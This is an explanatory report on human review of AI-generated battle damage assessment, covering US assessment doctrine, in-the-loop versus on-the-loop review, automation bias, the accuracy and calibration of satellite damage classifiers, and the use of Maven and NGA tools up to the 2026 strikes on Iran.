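# Human review of AI battle damage assessment and the formation of analyst trust

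## What battle damage assessment is and what supervising it means

Battle damage assessment (BDA) is an estimate of the damage a strike has done to its target. Military analysts base it mostly on satellite and drone images, but also on intercepted communications, pilots' reports and accounts from people on the ground. Commanders use it to decide whether to attack the target again. Traditionally, an analyst looked at the images and judged the damage. Software now makes some of these judgments, and analysts who used to make them check its output instead. How much that changes the job depends on fairly small details of procedure, so this section first describes the job when an analyst does all of it.

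### One shelter, three questions

*What Counts as a Win?*, an article in the online national security law journal Just Security, reduces battle damage assessment (BDA) to three questions: what physical damage the strike did, whether it impaired the target's function, and how this affects the adversary's wider system.

Suppose an aircraft bombs a hardened aircraft shelter at night. The shelter is a thick concrete arch with heavy doors where an air force parks a fighter. In the morning a satellite passes over, and an analyst compares the new image with an older one. The roof has a hole about a metre across, with soot around it and rubble on the concrete outside. The doors are shut. All of this is physical damage, meaning what is visibly broken, and a careful observer can describe it reasonably well from above. But the analyst could still be wrong about whether the bomb went through the roof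 or only chipped its outer layer, or might not realise that the crew hit the neighbouring shelter by mistake. According to Just Security, confirming whether a strike hit the right building, or whether an underground facility survived, often takes weeks.

Functional damage, meaning whether the target can still serve its purpose, is harder to assess. A shelter has to protect an aircraft and let it out again. If the bomb burst inside, the fighter is destroyed and the shelter is useless, though the arch looks nearly whole from above. If the blast only jammed the doors, the shelter is out of action until a repair crew frees them, which might take an afternoon. If the bomb failed to explode, the shelter has only a hole in it. An analyst can rarely tell these cases apart from one overhead image and has to reason from indirect signs, such as scorching around the door frame or, a day later, fresh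 tow marks leading out of the shelter. Because the evidence is indirect, two analysts who agree on every visible detail can still disagree about function.

Analysts also assess the air base as a system. Suppose it has twenty-four shelters, two runways and a fuel store. Losing one shelter barely reduces the number of flights the base can launch. If earlier strikes have cut both runways, even an undamaged shelter matters little for now, because the fighter inside cannot take off until engineers fill the craters.

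US doctrine turns the three questions into three numbered phases. The governing text is an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, CJCSI 3162.02A, *Methodology for Combat Assessment*, which appears among the course references in the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), dated August. The school, in Virginia Beach, trains US and allied personnel to select and assess targets. Its five-day course for assessors, set out in the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (2026), teaches the phases under these names:

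| Phase | Official name | What the assessor judges in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical damage assessment | The hole, the soot and the state of the doors |
| 2 | Functional damage assessment | Whether the shelter can still protect and release a fighter |
| 3 | Target system damage assessment | What the loss does to the base's ability to launch aircraft |

In Phase 1 the assessor also attaches a confidence level to the damage level, so a complete call covers both how bad the damage is and how sure the assessor is of it. The syllabus leaves the wording of both scales to the instruction. Intelligence agencies have standard confidence levels, which according to Just Security indicate the strength of the evidence behind a judgement. When the US Defense Intelligence Agency gave its first view of the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites "with low confidence", the phrase described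 the agency's evidence, not how much damage it thought the bombs had done. Damage and confidence levels are easy to confuse. "Severe damage, low confidence" and "light damage, high confidence" call for different next steps, since the obvious response to the first is to get another image.

Assessors learn this by target type. The course has separate lessons on the indicators of damage for hardened structures, ordinary buildings, electric power, fuel, transport links, ground forces and ships. In the exercises, students work through Phases 1 and 2 for a hardened structure and for a bridge or an airfield, then brief their findings on a single graphic. Phase 3 has its own, longer exercise. Organizing the course this way suggests that skill at assessing a collapsed warehouse does not automatically carry over to a bunker, and there is no obvious reason to expect software to be different.

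### Restrike or move on

In US doctrine, BDA is one of four parts of combat assessment, the sixth and last phase of the targeting cycle. The other three are an assessment of whether the weapon worked as intended, an assessment of harm to people and property around the target, and a re-attack recommendation, which turns the damage estimate into advice. Just Security phrases the commander's choice as "should we strike again, or move on?" A restrike is a further attack on a target that assessors judge was not destroyed or disabled.

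In rough outline, the assessor reports the damage to the shelter and the confidence level, targeting staff add a recommendation, and planners weigh the shelter against every other target that needs the same aircraft and bombs. Students in the school's staff course practice the end of this process by building a prioritized target list and then briefing a targeting board, whose recommendations go to the commander for approval. For targets that move or appear only briefly, the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and assessment has to keep up with the other steps.

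The recommendation depends on more than the damage. Planners may leave a working shelter alone because the runways are unusable. They may also send a second aircraft against a shelter that is probably wrecked, if the fighter inside would be dangerous enough had it survived. Damage assessments also go beyond field commanders to political leaders, who want evidence that an operation succeeded. Just Security regards this use as a constant source of pressure on analysts, and US officials and agencies have clashed over damage claims from the 1991 Gulf War to the 2025 Iran strikes.

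An assessor can make two serious errors about the shelter. One is to call it destroyed when it still works. The commander moves on, and some days later a fighter that nobody had listed as a threat takes off from it. This error tends to go unnoticed because planners have little reason to use another satellite pass on a target they count as destroyed. The other error is to call the shelter intact when the first bomb wrecked it. The commander then sends a second crew past the air defences to bomb a ruin, people living near the base face a second set of explosions, and another target goes untouched that night. This error can also go unnoticed, because images taken after the second strike show the combined damage from both bombs.

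The losses from leaving a working shelter alone and from striking again are rarely equal, so the analyst's confidence level matters as much as the label. Let *p* be the chance that the shelter still works, *M* the loss from leaving a working shelter alone, and *R* the loss from a restrike, including aircrew risk and munitions. Assume, generously, that a restrike always puts the shelter out of action. Leaving the shelter alone has an expected loss of *pM*, so the commander should strike again when *pM* is greater than *R*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *R/M*. If a surviving fighter would cause ten times the loss of a restrike, the threshold is 10 per cent. An analyst who is 85 per cent sure that the shelter is out of action has put *p* at 15 per cent, so the commander should strike again. If the fighter would cause only twice the loss of a restrike, the threshold rises to 50 per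 cent and the same assessment supports moving on. The commander could not compare *p* with either threshold if the analyst reported only "destroyed".

The point holds for anyone who passes the assessment up the chain of command, even though nobody has exact values for *M* and *R* in practice. It applies fairly strongly to a reviewer whose screen shows a label and two buttons.

### In the loop and on the loop

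Just Security lists peer review among the formal safeguards that intelligence agencies already apply to a judgement before they release it. With AI, software produces the first draft instead of a person. An operator is a person who makes an assessment from the imagery, while a reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects an assessment that software has made. The software is a decision aid when it supplies a classification or recommendation and leaves the decision to a person.

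Two stock phrases describe how much control a person has over an AI system's outputs. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, outputs take effect unless a supervising person steps in. Both phrases describe a procedure, though people often use them as if they described a type of machine. The same software with the same reviewer can fall under either.

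Suppose that overnight strikes hit 300 structures, including the shelter, and that the software has labelled them all by dawn. If the rules require the reviewer to approve every label before it enters the damage report, the reviewer is in the loop. At three minutes a structure, this takes fifteen hours, but the commander wants the report by noon. The reviewer could instead check one label in ten, which takes an hour and a half. The other 270 labels would enter the report unchecked, and the reviewer would then be on the loop. If the software gets 30 of the 300 labels wrong, a random sample will contain about three of those errors, so even a reviewer who catches every error in the sample leaves about 27 in the report. The sample gives a rough idea of the software's error rate, but only as far as the reviewer can spot errors from the same images the software used.

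Another option is to send the reviewer only the exceptions, for instance labels the software scored low. This also puts the reviewer on the loop. It uses the reviewer's time better than random sampling if wrong labels tend to have low scores. But it doesn't catch wrong labels with high scores, so if the software wrongly labels our shelter "destroyed" with a score of 0.97, no one opens the image.

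Some designs are borderline. A screen may ask for approval of every label but enter the label anyway after ten minutes without a response. Whatever the manual calls this, the reviewer is on the loop, because a label can take effect without approval. A reviewer who clicks "approve" 300 times in twenty minutes is still in the loop by the definition, since nothing takes effect without the click. Whether the reviewer catches any errors at four seconds per label is an empirical question that the definition doesn't settle. For the same reason, an outsider learns little from an official assurance that a system such as Maven, the US military's AI targeting platform, has a human in the loop, unless the review procedure is also known.

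It also matters which step a human reviews. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. At the air base, the damage label is a prediction, the advice to restrike is a recommendation, the commander decides and an aircrew executes. A force could truthfully say that a human approves every restrike while its reviewers check only a sample of the damage labels. The two serious errors would then be treated very differently. If a wrecked shelter is labelled "intact", the label leads to a proposed restrike, which somebody has to review before an aircraft leaves. But an intact shelter labelled "destroyed" leads to no proposal, and nobody has to approve moving on, so the error that leaves a working fighter on the base gets the least human attention. I think any serious version of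 the safeguard would cover the labels as well as the strikes.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Even where the procedure has a person examine the image, the result depends on how that person judges the software. Researchers who study how people work with automation use a few terms for this, with different meanings.

*Trust* is what the reviewer believes about the aid, for example that it is usually right about shelters. *Reliance* is what the reviewer does with its output, such as approving a "destroyed" label without opening the older image. Trust and reliance often go together, but a reviewer with a low opinion of the software may approve its label because the report is due in five minutes, and one who thinks highly of it may still check every shelter because the rules require it. An experiment that measures only how much people say they trust an aid therefore does not measure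 their reliance on it.

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the aid's reliability on the case at hand. If software correctly assesses 95 in 100 ordinary buildings but only 70 in 100 hardened shelters, a reviewer who has learned only that it is "about 90 per cent accurate" will trust it too little on the buildings and too much on the shelters, where the interior behind a small hole may be gutted or barely damaged.

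*Automation bias* means relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants. It can lead to errors of commission or omission. In a commission error, the reviewer follows wrong advice, for example by approving the software's "destroyed" label for the shelter even though fresh tow marks plainly lead out of its doors. In an omission error, the reviewer misses something the aid failed to flag. For example, the software leaves the shelter off its list of structures that need a second look, so the reviewer never opens the image with the tow marks. Omission errors are presumably the bigger worry for reviewers who handle only exceptions, since they see only what is on the list.

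*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error: rejecting an aid's advice when the aid is reliable enough to follow. For example, a reviewer remembers that the software's mistake about a bridge embarrassed the team last week, so he rejects its correct assessment that the shelter was destroyed, and a crew flies an unnecessary second mission.

None of this can be judged from a single outcome. Suppose the software is right about 90 shelters in 100, and the analyst, working alone from the same images, would be right about 80. If the analyst approves everything, ten wrong labels go through. If the analyst overrules the software whenever they disagree, the final labels are the analyst's own, and twenty are wrong. Approving everything is therefore the better policy when the analyst has nothing else to go on. The ten errors are evidence of automation bias only if the images contained signs, like the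 tow marks, that would have let the analyst tell the wrong labels from the right ones. The analyst improves on the software only by overturning more wrong labels than right ones.

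## How software judges damage in images and how often it is right

Reviewers can spot wrong labels more easily if they know how the software labels damage and where it tends to fail. Nearly all the public research on such software is civilian. In 2022 a US Defense Department information centre received a request for research that could help automate physical damage assessment from satellite images. The reply, *Machine Learning (ML) to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022), singled out one study of the Syrian civil war as promising. Most of the other work dealt with natural disasters, and Knight included it in the hope that the methods would carry over to battle damage. The search was quick, since the centre spends at most four hours on a free inquiry, but the standard training data in 2026 still comes from natural disasters.

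### From two images to a label

The software usually starts with one image from before the strike and one from after. It has to line them up so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both. This is hard because the satellite rarely passes at the same angle twice. Tall buildings lean in different directions in the two images, and shadows change with the height of the sun. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi and colleagues, 2024) compared images of the Ukrainian city of Mariupol from July 2021 and August 2022, after correcting both for terrain and camera tilt and putting them on the same map grid. Errors can remain after this kind of preparation. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested software on images of the Turkish town of İslahiye from before and after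 the 2023 earthquakes. The later image was up to five metres out of line with the building outlines, and the researchers had to shift it. At an air base, an error of five metres could put rubble from a neighbouring building inside the outline of an undamaged shelter.

Next the software finds the structures. Some systems use a separate neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, to mark every building in the earlier image. Risso and colleagues instead took the outlines from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that the map's coverage and accuracy vary by region. A military force has coordinates for its intended targets, so this step should be easier in BDA, at least when the bomb landed where the crew aimed it.

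Knight describes four designs that a Google team tried for detecting damaged buildings in images taken before and after the 2010 Haiti earthquake. One stacked the two images and fed them to the network together. Another used only the later image, which avoids misalignment but discards the earlier one. The other two, called twin-tower designs, reduced each image to a set of abstract features and compared those instead of raw pixels, so that small misalignments mattered less. The twin-tower version that subtracted one set of features from the other did best, with an "area under the curve" of 0.832. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of one damaged and one undamaged building, the software gives the damaged one the higher damage score about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

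Finally, the software assigns a damage class and a confidence score. Many networks produce a probability for each class at every pixel. Guo and colleagues average these over the building's outline and take the most probable class. Suppose the averages for the shelter are 0.15 for no damage, 0.10 for minor damage, 0.35 for major damage and 0.40 for destroyed. The label is "destroyed", even though the other classes have a combined probability of 0.60. A reviewer needs the scores as well as the label to see that the shelter is a close call between major damage and destroyed. With the scores, a force can also set a rule such as "report a target as destroyed only above 0.90".

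### What radar adds

An ordinary satellite camera needs daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar sends out its own microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. After a night strike in bad weather, radar may provide the only overhead images for days.

Radar images are also harder to read than photographs. The brightness of a radar pixel depends on how strongly a surface returns the pulse, which has little to do with how the surface looks to the eye. Radar also places objects by their distance from the sensor, so the top of a tall building can appear in front of its base, an effect called layover. A grainy noise called speckle covers the whole image and blurs the edges of buildings. People's accuracy varies with the type of sensor, so a reviewer who is good at checking labels from photographs may be worse at it with radar.

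Software has less trouble with radar images. Cioppa and colleagues report results from BRIGHT, a dataset that combines photographs and radar images from 14 disasters, some of them human-made. The score is mean intersection over union, which divides the area that both the software and the human annotators assigned to a class by the area that either assigned to it, then averages the results over the classes. The software scored 65.6 per cent when radar was the only imagery from after the event, 69.8 with photographs, and 70.8 with both. Radar therefore adds about one point when a good photograph exists, and scores about four points lower when it has to replace one. That loss seems acceptable if radar provides an image sooner. But BRIGHT uses commercial radar that resolves details of a metre or less, and Cioppa and colleagues say that radar from Sentinel-1, the free European satellite, is not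 enough by itself to assess single buildings.

### The xBD dataset

Most of these networks learned what damage looks like from xBD. The Defense Innovation Unit, a US military office that works with commercial technology, created it for a 2019 competition called xView2. It contains pairs of satellite images from 19 disasters, including earthquakes, wildfires, floods and hurricanes, with outlines of about 850,000 buildings. Annotators gave each building one of four classes:

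| Class | What the annotators looked for |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burning or structural damage |
| Minor damage | Missing roof elements, visible cracks, partial burning, or water around the building |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or the roof has collapsed, or water or mud surrounds the building |
| Destroyed | Complete collapse, scorching, burial under water or mud, or no building left |

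Software has improved greatly on this dataset. Figures collected by Cioppa and colleagues show that the original baseline model scored 0.27 on the competition's overall measure, where 1 is perfect, and the best model in a later comparison scored 0.82. Guo and colleagues find that recent methods differ by only about a point.

The damage classes describe hurricane damage better than bomb damage. For an aircraft shelter with a metre-wide hole in its roof, the nearest description is "missing roof elements", which counts as minor damage even if the bomb went off inside and wrecked the fighter. The hole also covers only about four pixels in an image with half-metre pixels.

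### Measuring errors on 1,000 targets

About three quarters of the buildings in xBD have no damage, so a program that labelled every building "no damage" would be right about 75 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore use measures other than overall accuracy.

Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets and destroys 700. The software correctly labels 90 per cent of the destroyed targets, which is its *sensitivity* (also called recall), and 85 per cent of the 300 others, which is its *specificity*.

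| Software's call | Really destroyed | Really not destroyed | Total calls | Share of calls wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Destroyed" | 630 | 45 | 675 | 6.7% |
| "Not destroyed" | 70 | 255 | 325 | 21.5% |

The last column matters most in practice because the reviewer sees the software's calls but not the targets' true condition. A "not destroyed" call is about three times as likely to be wrong as a "destroyed" call, even though the software is better at recognizing destroyed targets than surviving ones. There are so many destroyed targets that even the lower error rate on them produces many wrong "not destroyed" calls. If the commander followed every call, 70 restrikes would hit targets that were already destroyed, and 45 targets that needed a restrike would not get one.

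*Precision* is the share of a given call that is correct, here 93.3 per cent for "destroyed". The *F1 score* combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct "destroyed" calls, FP is the number of wrong ones, and FN is the number of destroyed targets the software missed. Here F1 is 1,260 / 1,375, or 91.6 per cent. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the percentages of each class that the software labels correctly. Here it is the average of 90 and 85, or 87.5 per cent.

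Precision, the share of "destroyed" calls that are correct, falls when destruction is rare, even if sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy stay the same. *Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (Mueller, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 90 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity, in which only 100 of 100,000 images show destruction. The software finds 90 of the 100 but also raises 14,985 false alarms, so more than 99 per cent of its "destroyed" calls are wrong, although its balanced accuracy is 87.5 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of destroyed and intact buildings, the same software would have a precision of 86 per cent.

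Mueller and colleagues divided satellite images of Aleppo into small squares and trained a network to find the ones with destroyed buildings. Even in September 2016, after years of bombardment, only 2.8 per cent of the squares contained one. Average precision, which summarizes precision across all possible score thresholds, was 0.82 on an artificially balanced sample and 0.11 at the real proportions. It rose to 0.33 when they added a second program that also used the scores of neighbouring squares and of earlier and later dates. Across six Syrian cities, average precision ranged from 0.12 in Daraa, where about 1 per cent of the squares were destroyed, to 0.68 in Hama. They concluded that people would need to verify the output where destruction is rare.

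BDA is much easier on a list of targets that aircraft have just bombed than in a search of a whole city for unreported damage, because a large share of the listed targets really are destroyed. If a headquarters then used the same software for the citywide search, it could do badly, and a reviewer who had learned to trust it on the target list would have little warning.

### From disasters to war

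Risso and colleagues tested directly whether software trained on disasters works in war. They applied four networks from the winning entry in the xView2 competition to a heavily damaged part of Mariupol with 6,310 labelled buildings. They first used the networks unchanged, then retrained them on three quarters of the area and tested them on the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had tested on every quarter.

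With two classes, damaged and undamaged, the best results after retraining were an F1 of 69 per cent and a balanced accuracy of 86 per cent. With three classes (none, moderate, and severe or destroyed), they were 59 and 79 per cent. Balanced accuracy is higher partly because it does not measure what share of the software's assignments to each class are wrong.

The headline two-class and three-class results come from different networks. The network that did best at telling damaged from undamaged buildings was among the worst at identifying severe or destroyed ones, the class a commander cares about most. It scored only 30 per cent on that class in the three-class test, down from 49 per cent before retraining. Retraining helped most with moderate damage, where it raised the F1 of the best three-class network from 31 to 72 per cent. Risso and colleagues attribute this to war damage looking different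 from disaster damage.

The networks were also retrained and tested on the same city and the same pair of images. A force entering a new theatre would have no labels for that area at first, so its software would be closer to the networks before retraining, which individually scored between 38 and 47 per cent with three classes.

An F1 of 69 per cent measures how closely the software agrees with people who read satellite images. The Mariupol labels came from a United Nations analysis of satellite images and from civil engineers who looked at the images themselves. The Aleppo labels also came from people reading satellite images, and nobody had checked them on the ground. If a bomb gutted a building but left the roof intact, the annotators and the software could both call it undamaged, and the software's answer would be scored as correct.

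### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

For *Changes in Gaza* (2025), Zheng, Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 922 image pairs from 2023 and 2024 and trained a network to mark six kinds of change, such as building damage and new camps. Its overall F1 was 69.25 per cent, which can't be compared with the similar Mariupol figure because the two tasks are too different. For building damage alone, precision was 98.9 per cent and recall 75.3 per cent. Nearly everything the network marked as building damage was correct, but it missed about a quarter of the damaged area.

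These figures are probably optimistic. Zheng and colleagues split the images at random, so training and test images came from the same places, and they reported results from the version of the network that did best on the test set. The pixels are also 3.2 metres wide, so the hole in our shelter would fill less than a tenth of one.

Guo and colleagues found a more worrying weakness, which is that software can score well on xBD by judging a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. This works because disaster damage comes in clusters. If a tsunami has flattened every house around a building, it has probably flattened that one too. Each of the nine models they tested missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones.

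Such buildings might be harder to assess, so Guo and colleagues also cut buildings out of their images and pasted them, unchanged, into other neighbourhoods. They report this test for seven of the models, leaving out floods, where the water around a building is part of the definition of damage. The models called an intact building damaged 73 to 87 per cent of the time when it was placed among badly damaged ones. They recognised damage in a damaged building placed among intact ones only 11 to 23 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models still reported damage at more than half of the empty sites.

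This matters a lot for BDA because a precision strike is meant to damage one building and leave the rest of the street intact. Software with this bias would tend to label the target intact and prompt a needless restrike. The opposite error could happen at the air base. If the crew hits the neighbouring shelters by mistake, the software may label the intended one damaged because of the wreckage around it, and a working fighter stays on the base. These errors are at least fairly predictable, because they occur on targets that look different from their surroundings.

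A high overall benchmark score does not ensure that a model does well on buildings that differ from their neighbours. The xView2 winner had the best overall score of the nine models but ranked fifth on these buildings, which make up 3.6 per cent of the test set. In İslahiye, 43 per cent of the damaged buildings stood among intact ones, so errors that hardly affect the benchmark score could be common in a real town.

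Guo and colleagues also offer a partial fix, which adds two small networks to an existing model. The first receives only the building and a thin rim around it, and they trained the second on buildings with swapped surroundings. The additions cut errors on buildings that differ from their neighbours by 8 to 18 per cent. Even so, the first network missed 38 to 46 per cent of isolated destroyed buildings, perhaps because isolated damage is rare in the training data and looks different from the debris of a flattened district.

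Cioppa and colleagues are sceptical of the scores, arguing in their October 2026 chapter that researchers define the task inconsistently. One team counts pixels, another counts buildings, and a third merges "no building" with "undamaged building". They also object to ranking methods by F1 alone, since a user who wants to avoid false alarms needs a different method from one who wants to miss no damage. They know of no reliable way to predict how well a method will do on new data. On BRIGHT, models scored below 40 per cent on a disaster from which they had no labelled examples, against about 50 per cent with full training. A few labelled examples from the new disaster raised the best model's score only from 39.4 to 43.2 per cent.

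### When a confidence score is calibrated

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. If the software gives 200 shelters a score of 0.90 for "destroyed", about 180 of them should turn out to be destroyed. If only 150 were destroyed, the software is overconfident, and the chance that a given shelter survived is 25 per cent, not the 10 per cent the score implies. A commander could compare a calibrated score directly with the restrike threshold from the air-base example.

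Software can be accurate without being calibrated. F1 depends only on the final labels, and the area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. None of the measures that Cioppa and colleagues list for the main benchmarks tests calibration. They suggest that a future competition could ask for a damage level from 0 to 100 per cent and a separate confidence score, and they expect the results to show how much the field still has to improve. US assessors already report both in Phase 1.

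A score can also be calibrated in one campaign and wrong in the next. The simplest cause is a change in the share of targets destroyed. Suppose the software in the 1,000-target example correctly displays "93%" next to every "destroyed" call. In the next theatre the targets are tougher, and the force destroys only 200 of 1,000. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software still displays "93%" next to each of its 300 "destroyed" calls, but 120 of them are wrong, so the correct figure is 60%.

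In practice sensitivity and specificity would probably change as well. Another theatre has different building materials and street layouts. A new sensor may have larger pixels or a different viewing angle. A new weapon may leave a small entry hole where the training images had rubble. *Near–Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) notes that models trained on wildfires often do poorly in cities at war, where fires are brief and scattered. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026), a study of bomb craters, used images from one region and one satellite source, and cautions that its results may not hold for other soils, seasons or sensors.

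The score may not reflect any of these problems. A typical classifier divides 100 per cent among the classes it was trained on, and it has no class for "unlike anything in the training images". It can therefore give one of its classes a high score when the image shows a kind of damage it was never trained on. Engineers can recalibrate the scores, but they need images of targets from the new theatre whose real condition is known.

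### Why function is harder to judge from above

All of these accuracy figures concern physical damage, and even for that, overhead images work best at the extremes of damage. Cioppa and colleagues note that photographs from above reliably show collapsed buildings, but roofs, debris and shadows can hide cracked walls and internal collapse. Mueller and colleagues left "moderate" and "severe" damage out of their training labels because the images did not show signs of them clearly or consistently enough.

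The xBD classes describe how a building looks and do not record functional damage, which is the loss of its ability to do its job. A network trained on them therefore has no examples showing that a power station can stop working after losing one transformer. A "destroyed" label usually implies loss of function, since a collapsed shelter protects nothing. A "minor damage" label, such as one for the small hole in the shelter roof, is little help in judging function, and more training on the same kind of images and labels would not change that. A reviewer with only the same two images has the same problem and would need other evidence, such as a later image or an intercepted call for a repair crew.

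## How analysts moved from making assessments to reviewing them

Image analysts became reviewers mainly because militaries collected far more imagery than people could look at. Software first took over the search for vehicles and people in drone video. Official descriptions of the reviewer's job still deal mostly with detecting objects and people, and almost all public detail on how people review damage labels comes from disaster relief.

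### Too much footage

Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes analysts' old job as searching drone video frame by frame for objects that might appear only briefly. There were never enough people to do it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

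Analysts also spent much of their time gathering data. They consulted separate systems for video, radar and intercepted signals, and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that 97 per cent of the time went on gathering data and 3 per cent on analysis. He was describing the problem his own project set out to solve, so he was probably exaggerating, but the complaint is common.

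For the bombed shelter, one analyst found the older image, waited for the new one, and looked for the pilot's report on another system before judging the damage. The process was slow, but by the end the analyst had handled all the evidence.

### Project Maven and the yellow boxes

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have software make the first pass through drone video. Google, the first contractor, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. The name "Maven" now refers to two things that news reports often confuse. NGA Maven is a set of computer-vision models that detect and identify objects. It belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform for displaying those detections alongside other data. In 2024 the version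 at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

A detection appears on the screen as a yellow box around an object in a satellite image or live video, and a person can confirm or correct the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects the object as a target, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the effects through the same interface. The analyst no longer has to find the object or gather the surrounding data.

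CSIS says that analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, that the platform makes this quick, and that targeting can speed up without loss of rigour. Its evidence is much better for speed than for rigour, because it gives no error rates for validated labels. Bounding boxes are also fairly easy to check, since a reviewer can usually see whether the thing in the box is a truck. Functional damage often can't be seen in the image, so validation that works well for detections could work badly for damage.

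Maven spread quickly. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, and the test "did not go especially well", according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

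The number of users is less certain. CSIS estimates about 80,000 by starting from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. But when NGA's director gave a figure of 20,000 that month, recorded in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), he was counting people who used NGA Maven through more than 35 different tools. CSIS may therefore have started from a figure for the wrong product. Most users of a general planning platform are also unlikely to be image analysts.

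### What is left for the analyst

In June 2026, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's head of operations, described how its analysts now work. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that analysts run computer vision on an image before examining it themselves, and that the software helps identify which images are worth opening. The analysts then interpret the objects. NGA puts their observations into a structured form and feeds them back into its models.

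Analysts also produce training data. Breaking Defense (2024) describes labelling at NGA as identifying an object and recording it in a form the model can learn from. Experienced people are valuable for this, and NGA director Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth has called them "coaches and mentors" to the models. A reviewer's mistakes also become more serious, because if a wrong label is approved and goes back into the training data, the next version of the model may learn the mistake.

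Nobody has published an equivalent description for BDA. If the same changes carried over, the job would look roughly like this:

| Task | Analyst as operator | Analyst as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to look at | Works through the list of struck targets | Opens the targets that software has flagged |
| Judging damage | Compares the images and forms a view | Approves or corrects a label already on the screen |
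| Hard cases | Come up in the ordinary run of work | Arrive together, as a queue of exceptions |
| Signing the product | Vouches for a personal judgement | Vouches for a judgement that software made first |
| Afterwards | Files the report | Returns corrections to the developers |

An analyst who assesses every target sees many plain ones, such as a warehouse with no roof, and learns what ordinary damage looks like. A reviewer who handles only exceptions sees mostly shelters whose damage is hard to judge. The reviewer handles fewer targets a day, but each one takes longer, so a planner who allows the average time per target from full assessment will allow too little.

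The last step, signing, has already changed for some products. In 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA was circulating intelligence marked "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the marking includes a matrix showing whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the product. This is more useful than a general warning because readers can see which step had no person in it. Whitworth also said that a person may still need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and navigation safety. NGA would not release the template and has not said whether damage assessments carry the marking. It is also unclear how the matrix would treat a label that software made and a reviewer approved after a glance.

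NGA also checks the models themselves. By May 2025 it had accredited two under a pilot scheme, including one used in NGA Maven. Accreditation gives a reviewer some reason to expect a model to work in general, but it doesn't show that a particular label is right. Whitworth put the agency's volume at millions of detections a day. Reviewing one million at five seconds each would take about 1,390 hours, or 174 people each working an eight-hour shift, so some detections presumably go unreviewed.

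### What is public about the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and more than 5,500 by 11 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. These are official counts of targets struck, and they don't show how many were destroyed.

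Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed afterwards that the campaign used Maven Smart System. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, he says the software processes data fast and a person adds context and legal judgement. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but he didn't name any systems. He also said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." That assurance covers decisions to strike a target again, but not decisions to move on from it.

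The most direct public evidence on BDA is a *Wall Street Journal* report from the first week of the war. According to The Decoder's summary, *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, AI tools were helping with intelligence, target selection, mission planning and battle damage assessment "at speeds not previously possible". Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) credits the same phrase to the *Washington Post*, so the two accounts should probably count as one report.

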